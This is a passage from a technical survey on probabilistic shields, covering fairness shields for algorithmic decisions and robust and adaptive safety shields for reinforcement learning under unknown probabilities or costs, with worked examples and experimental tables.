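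In the long run, the shield reverses a share $|p - \mu^*|$ of decisions. In the example, this share is 0.048 for the shield that settles at 0.652 and 0.2 for the one that settles at 0.5. No shield can move the long-run average that far with fewer reversals, because each reversal changes the number of acceptances by only one.

### How likely the average is to leave the running target

For a running target $[a,b]$ that contains both $p$ and the pivot, Cano and colleagues give the bound

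$$\Pr(\mu_t \notin [a,b]) \leq e^{-t(\mu^*-a)^2/32} + e^{-t(b-\mu^*)^2/32},$$

which applies once $t$ is at least 4 divided by the distance from $\mu^*$ to the nearer end of the target.

The bound is very loose for short records. For the shield that settles at 0.652 and a running target of $[0.5, 0.8]$, the bound is 0.99 after 1,000 decisions and 0.002 after 10,000. The true probability after 1,000 decisions is negligible, because the average of 1,000 independent decisions has a standard deviation of at most 0.016, the nearer end of the target is 0.148 away, and the shield pulls the average towards $\mu^*$.

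A small error probability at each moment doesn't imply a small probability of ever making an error. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, call the first guarantee pointwise and the second uniform. Running fairness requires the uniform guarantee. Here the bounds fall exponentially, so their sum over all later moments is finite. In the example, the probability of ever leaving the target from decision 20,000 onwards is at most about 0.002.

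The requirement that $p$ lie inside the running target excludes the important case of an algorithm whose own acceptance rate is intolerable. The published proof uses only the distances from $\mu^*$, so it doesn't need this requirement. However, the proof has a gap, because it applies an inequality for martingales (random processes with no drift) to a sum whose weights depend on later decisions. A different argument still gives an exponential bound, though possibly with other constants. When the running acceptance rate is above $\mu^*$, the next acceptance has probability at most $\mu^*$, and when it is below, at least $\mu^*$. A large deviation therefore requires a long stretch in which chance outweighs the shield's correction. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of bounded random variables, implies that such a stretch is exponentially unlikely.

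### Finding the least intrusive shield

If two energy functions have the same pivot and one is never lower than the other, then after a short starting period violations are no more likely with the higher one. Cano and colleagues use this to search a family of functions $\zeta_r$ that become steeper as $r$ increases from 0 to 1. Each function's fixed point is inside the limit target. For $p = 0.7$ and the targets $[0.4, 0.6]$ and $[0.49, 0.51]$, the pivot is 0.445 and the fixed point moves from 0.51 towards 0.49 as $r$ increases.

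The search works as follows:

1. Take the middle of the remaining range of $r$.
2. Compute the probability that the average leaves the running target between decisions $\tau$ and $T$.
3. Add the tail bound for all decisions after $T$.
4. If the total is at most $\delta$, continue with the less steep half of the range. Otherwise, continue with the steeper half. Stop when the result is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best in the family.

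Step 2 uses dynamic programming over the number of decisions $t$ and acceptances $c$. Let $V(t,c)$ be the probability of a violation from that point up to decision $T$. It is 1 if $t \geq \tau$ and $c/t$ is outside the running target. Otherwise, for $t < T$,

$$V(t,c) = f(c/t)\,V(t+1,c+1) + \big(1-f(c/t)\big)\,V(t+1,c),$$

and $V(T,c) = 0$. The same method can limit the expected number of violations instead, by adding 1 at each violation and continuing the calculation.

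A larger $T$ reduces reliance on the loose tail bound. The error falls exponentially with $T$, but computing time grows quadratically, because there are about $T^2/2$ combinations of $t$ and $c$. At $T = 15{,}000$, the largest value in the experiments, there are about 112 million combinations. A longer burn-in also makes the tail bound more accurate.

The resulting shield is the least intrusive only within the chosen family. It also ignores the cost of individual reversals, so it is as likely to reverse a clear case as a borderline one. Minimising expected cost while allowing a failure probability of $\delta$ is harder, because it also requires choosing which runs may fail. According to Cano and colleagues, a direct extension of the dynamic program for deterministic fairness shields would take time exponential in the horizon.

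### Two groups

For demographic parity, the shield tracks the gap between the acceptance rates of groups A and B. If the gap is above the pivot, it reverses acceptances in A and rejections in B, both with probability $\zeta$. Let $d = p_A - p_B$ be the gap without a shield. The fixed-point function becomes

$$f(\mu) = \begin{cases} d + (1-d)\,\zeta(\mu) & \text{if } \mu \leq k, \\ d - (1+d)\,\zeta(\mu) & \text{if } \mu > k. \end{cases}$$

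Suppose the original rates are 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B, and the designer wants the gap to settle at 0.1. The shield then needs a reversal probability of $0.2/1.3 \approx 0.154$ when the gap is 0.1. This lowers A's rate to 0.592 and raises B's to 0.492.

With two groups, the energy shield no longer makes the fewest possible reversals. If group A makes up 80 per cent of applicants, this shield reverses about 10 per cent of all decisions. Reversing a third of group B's rejections and leaving group A's decisions unchanged would produce the same gap but change only 4 per cent of all decisions.

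The gap still converges with probability 1, but the short-term bound is weaker. Its exponents shrink in proportion to the smaller group's share, and it has an extra term $\eta$ for the risk that one group has had too few applicants. The bound starts to apply after $(8/s)\ln(4/\eta)$ decisions, where $s$ is the smaller share. For $s = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.01$, that is 240. However, the proof treats a factor as constant when it actually grows as the smaller group shrinks, and including this factor raises the figure to about 360.

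### Unknown and changing rates

If $p$ is fixed but unknown, the shield can estimate it from the algorithm's original decisions and update the energy function after each one. The estimate converges to $p$, so the average still converges to the chosen $\mu^*$. In a simulation with $p = 0.65$, the average converged slightly more slowly than with the true rate. The tail bounds and the synthesis procedure assume a known $p$, so the short-term guarantee doesn't apply when $p$ is estimated.

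If the rate changes unpredictably, no shield can ensure convergence to a point without taking over the decisions entirely. An energy shield still confines the average in the long run to an interval $[l,u]$ around the pivot, where

$$\zeta(l) = l \qquad \text{and} \qquad \zeta(u) = 1-u.$$

Even if the algorithm accepts everyone, the final acceptance probability above the pivot is only $1 - \zeta(\mu)$. When $\mu$ exceeds $u$, this probability is less than $\mu$, so the average falls. The quadratic function from the example guarantees only the interval $[0.226, 0.774]$, while the steeper exponential with the same pivot guarantees about $[0.433, 0.567]$.

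| Setting | In the long run | After the burn-in |
|---|---|---|
| One known, fixed rate | converges to a chosen value | exponential bound |
| Two groups with known, fixed rates | gap converges to a chosen value | weaker bound, once both groups are large enough |
| One unknown, fixed rate | converges to a chosen value | no bound |
| One unknown, changing rate | stays near or within an interval | no bound |

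### Comparison with deterministic shields

Cano and colleagues included energy shields in their test of the Static-Fair and Dynamic shields on 500 applicants. The gap had a running target of $\pm 0.15$ and a limit target of $\pm 0.075$. The table adds the energy shield and the gap after a third of the run, averaged over the same 18 combinations of dataset, attribute and classifier.

| Shield | Gap after a third of the run | Final gap | Reversals |
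|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.043 | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Static-Fair | 0.045 | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 0.072 | 0.072 | 5.9 |

The energy shield had a smaller final gap than Static-Fair in 15 of the 18 combinations. The exceptions were all three classifiers on German Credit with gender as the attribute, where the shield made about one reversal per run or fewer. With the classifier trained only for accuracy, its final gap there was 0.095, outside the limit target. The algorithm's long-run gap was probably close to the target already, so the shield did little to reduce short-term variation. These results don't directly test running fairness, because they give the gap at only two points in time.

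Before energy shields, *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (2020) introduced FairCo, which also corrects unfairness gradually during operation. It adjusts rankings in proportion to the unfairness accumulated so far. The strength of the correction doesn't affect whether FairCo converges, but a high value can cause oscillation and a low one slows convergence. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) notes that later work derived this kind of controller from an optimisation problem that maximises relevance under limits on exposure. FairCo changes the ranking itself, whereas a shield can work with a finished decision from an algorithm that nobody can modify.

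### Is certainty worth the extra reversals?

A single acceptance rate is easy to control with certainty. Cano and colleagues describe a rule that accepts whenever the average so far is at or below the desired value and rejects otherwise, which keeps the average after $t$ decisions within $1/t$ of that value on every run. For a desired value of 0.5, the rule alternates between acceptance and rejection, regardless of what the algorithm proposes, so it reverses half of all decisions. An energy shield that moves the average from 0.7 to 0.5 reverses a fifth.

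A less intrusive deterministic shield intervenes only when the next decision would leave the target. In a test with $p = 0.3$, this shield stayed near the edge of the running target when tuned to $[0.4, 0.6]$. When tuned to $[0.49, 0.51]$, it met the stricter target but intervened almost as much as possible. Much of this intervention is temporary. After 100 decisions, only 49, 50 or 51 acceptances fit the narrow target, so the shield controls nearly every decision. As more decisions are made, its reversal rate falls towards $0.49 - 0.3 = 0.19$, slightly below the 0.2 rate of an energy shield that settles at 0.5.

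Random reversals therefore mainly have the advantage of a gentler start and a gradual approach to the limit target. Whether a failure probability is acceptable depends on the consequences of a violation. If 1,000 platforms each use a shield with $\delta = 0.05$, up to 50 can be expected to break the running target. If every violation is a breach of the law, a deterministic guarantee is worth some extra reversals.

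With a single rate, a designer could also combine an energy shield inside the running target with a deterministic override at its edges. Once the average is inside the target and the target is at least $1/t$ wide, one of the two possible decisions always keeps the average inside. If the fixed point is away from the edges, the override eventually stops acting and the average still converges. With two groups, this combination can fail because one more applicant from a small group may push the gap between the groups past the limit whichever decision the shield makes.

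## Shields when probabilities or costs are unknown

Most of the shields and policies described so far need the exact probabilities, and finding the cheapest policy also requires the costs. Designers often lack one or the other. Unknown costs are easier to handle, because the designer can still work out which behaviour is safe before the controller starts. If the probabilities are unknown, whether an action counts as safe depends on how much data there is. But a requirement on every possible run, such as a fairness shield's bias limit, can hold even if the estimated applicant distribution is wrong.

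### Known probabilities and unknown costs

Junges and colleagues developed what they believed to be the first method for this case. In their janitor example, the designer initially knows only a lower and an upper bound on the cost of each movement.

The method computes a list of allowed actions for every state, such that every memoryless policy that keeps to the list meets the failure limit $\lambda$. Let $x(s)$ be an upper bound on the failure probability from state $s$ under any such policy. Then $x(s_0) \leq \lambda$ at the initial state, $x(s) = 1$ in bad states, every state has at least one allowed action, and for every allowed action

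$$x(s) \geq \sum_{s' \in S} \delta(s,a)(s')\, x(s').$$

A solver searches for a list that satisfies these conditions, and the program then adds actions until any further addition would violate them. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015), which studies such lists for stochastic games, proves that finding a list with the lowest total penalty for blocked actions is NP-hard.

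One list usually can't cover all safe policies. In the earlier example with two decisions and a limit of 0.2, the system may take the risky action once but not twice. A list that allows it at both decisions also allows the unsafe policy, so the designer needs two lists. Junges and colleagues show that the number of forbidden combinations can grow exponentially with the number of states, and they therefore work through the lists one at a time:

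1. Compute a safe list that excludes the policies already considered.
2. Let a learner explore within the list, record the costs it meets and find the cheapest policy there.
3. Compute the lowest expected cost of any policy, safe or not, using the lower bound for every cost still unknown.
4. Stop if the best safe policy meets the cost target or matches the bound from step 3, or if no new list exists. Otherwise, return to step 1.

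Suppose every action in the example costs between 1 and 10, but the exact costs are not yet known. At the first decision, the risky action actually costs 2 and the careful one costs 6. At the second, the risky action costs 3 and the careful one costs 4. A run that fails at the first decision never reaches the second.

| Round | Allowed at first decision | Allowed at second decision | Best safe cost so far | Lower bound |
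|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | careful | $2 + 0.9 \times 4 = 5.6$ | $2 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2.9$ |
| 2 | careful | both | 5.6 | $2 + 0.9 \times 3 = 4.7$ |

With a cost target of 6, the search ends after the first round. With a target of 5, it ends after the second because no safe deterministic policy is left to try, so none meets the target. This doesn't follow from the lower bound, which comes from the unsafe policy that takes both risks. A randomised policy could do slightly better by occasionally taking both risks, but the implementation considers only deterministic policies.

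Junges and colleagues tested the method on the janitor task, on a machine that must follow a line, and on an explorer that must keep in contact with its controller.

| Task | States | Lowest safe cost | Bounds after first round | Later bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janitor | 625 | 88.6 | 84 to 88.6 | 84 to 88.6 (round 2) |
| Line following | 455 | 716.0 | 715.4 to 717.1 | 715.9 to 716.5 (round 13) |
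| Explorer, small | 823 | 54.5 | 0.3 to 113.3 | 0.3 to 57.3 (round 3) |
| Explorer, large | 1,495 | 72.9 | 0.42 to 163.1 | 0.42 to 78.2 (round 7) |

On the first two tasks, a single list was enough to get close to the best cost. The explorer's lower bound stayed near zero because a policy that never communicates has a very low cost but is unsafe. Junges and colleagues suggest computing the bound with multi-objective model checking, which would give the lowest cost of any safe policy under the optimistic costs. They also found that a list that allows many actions isn't always useful, since the solver can allow everything in parts of the model that the robot can no longer reach.

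### Intervals instead of probabilities

An interval MDP gives a range for each transition probability. It is a special case of a robust MDP, which assigns to each state and action a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible distributions over next states. To plan for the worst case, the designer treats the problem as a game in which the controller picks the action and an opponent picks the distribution. Value iteration for the lowest failure probability becomes

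$$x_{k+1}(s) = \min_{a \in A(s)} \; \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s' \in S} \mu(s')\, x_k(s').$$

With intervals, the inner maximum is easy to compute. Every next state gets its minimum probability, and the remainder goes to the most dangerous states first, each up to its maximum. For example, suppose an action leads to failure with probability 0.02 to 0.08, to a delay with probability 0.1 to 0.3 and to delivery with probability 0.7 to 0.9. A delayed parcel fails with probability 0.3. The minimum probabilities add up to 0.82. Of the remaining 0.18, failure gets 0.06 and delay gets 0.12, so the worst-case failure probability is $0.08 + 0.22 \times 0.3 = 0.146$.

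Worst-case planning can block an action that looks safer than one it allows. In *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025) compute lists of allowed actions that are safe for every probability in the intervals. In their example, a robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.65. It can choose a fast action, which succeeds with an estimated probability of 0.78, or a safer one that it has to perform twice. If each estimate may be off by 0.1, only the fast action is allowed, probably because the error affects the safer action twice. Reducing the possible error to 0.05, or the required probability to 0.6, allows both.

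### Five failures in a hundred trials

Suppose the only available action failed in 5 of 100 trials and the limit on the failure probability is 0.1. The estimated probability is 0.05, half the limit. The Clopper-Pearson method, which uses the exact distribution of the number of failures, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.113. The upper end exceeds the limit, so the requirement is infeasible for a robust shield.

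A real model has many unknown probabilities, and their intervals must all be correct at the same time. The usual approach is to divide the permitted error probability equally among the intervals. With 1,000 probabilities and an overall confidence of 95 per cent, each interval may be wrong with a probability of only 0.00005, so it must be much wider than if it were the only one.

| Data | Estimate | Upper end, one unknown probability | Upper end, 1,000 unknown probabilities |
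|---|---|---|---|
| 5 failures in 100 trials | 0.05 | 0.113 | 0.197 |
| 10 failures in 200 trials | 0.05 | 0.090 | 0.142 |
| 30 failures in 600 trials | 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.096 |

The action and the limit are the same in every row. Only the amount of data changes the answer from "infeasible" to "feasible".

The lower end of the interval helps distinguish an infeasible requirement from a lack of data. If even the most favourable probabilities in the intervals break the limit, the requirement is infeasible at the stated confidence. After 5 failures in 100 trials, a limit of 0.01 is infeasible in this sense, but a limit of 0.1 may still be feasible, and more data is needed to decide.

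The choice of interval also matters. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity. For $n$ trials and a permitted error $\tau$, the interval extends on each side of the estimate by

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2n}}.$$

For 100 trials and $\tau = 0.05$ this is 0.136, so the upper end is 0.186 instead of 0.113. The paper also centres its intervals on an estimate smoothed with a prior, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency. With few trials and a strong prior, the inequality therefore doesn't strictly guarantee the stated confidence.

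The shield in that paper uses a fixed dataset and allows an action if its worst-case failure probability is below a threshold. The guarantee assumes that every state has such an action, so it doesn't cover the fallback rule for states that have none. In tests on four tasks with 1,000 runs per setting, shielded learners did better than unshielded ones when data were scarce. In a Pac-Man task with about 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs did better on average than the unshielded runs.

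### A robust shield with risk budgets

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine intervals with a risk budget, so that their guarantee covers the whole run. As before, the controller submits a probability $v(a)$ for each action and divides its budget $q$ among the possible next states. The shield now checks the division against the worst distribution:

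$$\sum_{a \in A(s)} v(a) \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s' \in S} \mu(s')\, \alpha_a(s') \leq q.$$

Here $\alpha_a(s')$ is the budget for state $s'$ after action $a$. It must be at least as large as an upper bound on the lowest worst-case failure probability from $s'$.

If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, every policy under this shield meets the failure limit. The shield also allows every policy that is safe for all probabilities in the intervals, if the bounds on the lowest failure probabilities are exact.

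The courier shows what uncertainty costs. Suppose the failure probabilities of the two routes are unknown, the failure limit is 0.1, and the observed frequencies happen to equal the true values of 0.2 and 0.02. With a 95 per cent interval for each route, the shield permits the following:

| Trials per route | Highest probability of the short route | Expected cost | True failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
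| 100 | 0.13 | 5.47 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 4.58 | 0.084 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.44 | 4.22 | 0.1 |

A shield that relies on point estimates has no such margin. If the courier happens to see 15 failures in 100 trials on the short route and 1 in 100 on the long route, the estimates are 0.15 and 0.01. The shield then permits the short route with probability 0.64, and the true failure probability is 0.136.

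Samples alone can't prove that an outcome is impossible, so the designer must either know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for every transition that does. If this minimum is 0.001, ruling out another outcome at 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,700 trials that all have the same outcome.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used both assumptions in tests on two versions of each of three tasks. They drew between 10 and 20,000 simulator samples for every state and action, with an overall confidence of 95 per cent. The shield's model for Pac-Man, which again left out the coins, had 4,624 states.

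| Task | Required probability of staying safe |
|---|---|
| Media streaming, both versions | 0.5 |
| Bomb grid | 0.5 |
| Bomb grid, with medical help required soon after a bomb | 0.99 |
| Pac-Man | 0.95 |
| Pac-Man, slippery | 0.5 |

Every robust shield the program could build met the required probability. With too few samples, it couldn't build one for slippery Pac-Man, the same false infeasibility as in the small example. Shields built from point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required probability at small and moderate sample sizes. As the number of samples increased, the rewards under the robust shields approached those under a shield built from the exact probabilities.

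The measured satisfaction rates are weak evidence on their own. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, repeated for three random seeds, and a single failure in 15 episodes gives a rate of 0.933. That is too coarse to check a requirement of 0.95 or 0.99, so for those tasks the case for safety depends on the proof. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any state. The media streaming model has 1,040 states and two actions, so taking 20,000 samples for each state-action pair would require more than 40 million simulated steps.

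### Learning the probabilities during operation

Brorholt and colleagues assume the designer knows which transitions are possible but has no simulator of this kind, so the data must come from the learner's own episodes. Their adaptive shield starts with no data. After every $u$ episodes, the program re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield, while the learner keeps improving its policy.

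A blocked action produces no data, so its interval never narrows and the shield may block it forever. One remedy is an optimistic shield, which assumes the most favourable probabilities. If an action's failure probability is between 0.1 and 0.3 and the limit is 0.2, a robust shield blocks it but an optimistic shield allows it. The other remedy is to explore outside the shield. In the experiments, the learner chose at random among all actions, including blocked ones, in 5 per cent of steps. When it explored only within the shield, it missed better routes in two of the five tasks.

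Brorholt and colleagues compared three ways to estimate probabilities. The first is a smoothed point estimate (MAP). The second uses Hoeffding intervals (PAC). The third, linearly updating intervals (LUI), starts with a wide interval and narrows it as data arrive. With the settings from the experiments, two possible outcomes and an initial LUI interval of almost 0 to 1, the small example gives:

| Data | MAP | LUI |
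|---|---|---|
| 5 failures in 100 trials | 0.119 | 0.045 to 0.136 |
| 30 failures in 600 trials | 0.063 | 0.049 to 0.066 |

The smoothing acts like nine extra observations of each outcome, so even the point estimate can make a feasible limit look infeasible. The LUI interval narrows as $1/n$, faster than the statistical error, which shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the interval becomes too narrow for the actual error. LUI also has no statistical guarantee. PAC intervals have one, but they need more data, and in some tests they stayed too wide to be useful.

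The tasks had between 202 and 2,000 states, and the researchers repeated each setting 100 times. The table shows the final policy's average reward and its failure probability for different update intervals, with robust LUI shields that have a risk threshold of 0.05 per decision.

| Task | Update every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94; 12.9% | 14.99; 10.5% | 14.89; 8.3% | 14.72; 7.0% |
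| Antlion | −10.74; 9.7% | −10.46; 11.0% | 5.27; 4.5% | 6.06; 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71; 5.4% | 84.78; 4.1% | 57.05; 3.6% | 57.93; 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 5.12; 0% | 5.12; 0% | 5.12; 0% | 5.12; 0% |
| Gravity | −2.32; 0% | 2.95; 1.9% | 8.27; 3.9% | 12.92; 8.2% |

No update interval is best for every task. Frequent updates made the final policy less safe in the aircraft task but safer in the gravity task. The first update matters most, and rewards often drop after it because the restrictions on the learner suddenly change.

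In most tasks, the adaptive shield led to about as many safety violations during training as a shield with the exact probabilities. Without a shield, the final policy failed in 40.1 per cent of episodes in the crossroads task and 99.2 per cent in the gravity task. But robust shields weren't always safer than optimistic ones. In the aircraft task, the learner soon found an imperfect route and collected most of its data there. The intervals on that route narrowed, so the route looked safer than unexplored alternatives and the robust shield kept the learner on it.

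### Guarantees during and after learning

The methods differ in when their guarantees begin.

| Method | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe lists, unknown costs | every policy tried meets the failure limit | lowest cost among safe memoryless deterministic policies, once the search is complete |
| Robust budget shield | every policy meets the limit, at the stated confidence | same safety guarantee; cost approaches the best possible as data increase |
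| Shield from a fixed dataset | no interaction with the real system | every allowed action can be continued safely enough, at the stated confidence; no limit on the whole run |
| Adaptive shield | no formal guarantee | no formal guarantee; estimates converge only for actions that the learner keeps trying |

The robust shield's guarantee applies only after the samples have been collected. Collecting them is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would have to try dangerous actions without protection. PROSH, which learns a cost estimate instead of a model, avoids this separate phase, but its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

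A confidence of 95 per cent means that at most 5 per cent of datasets would be misleading. A shield built from a misleading dataset may break the limit in every episode until somebody replaces it. If the failure limit is 0.1, the overall probability that an episode fails, counting both sources of error, is at most $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.145$.

Recomputing the intervals as data arrive weakens the confidence further, because each new set of intervals may miss the true values. An operator who checks after every trial and stops as soon as the upper end falls below the limit is more likely to stop because of a run of unusually good results. For ten planned updates, dividing the permitted error probability by ten for each update restores the overall confidence, but it widens the intervals and the requirement takes longer to appear feasible.
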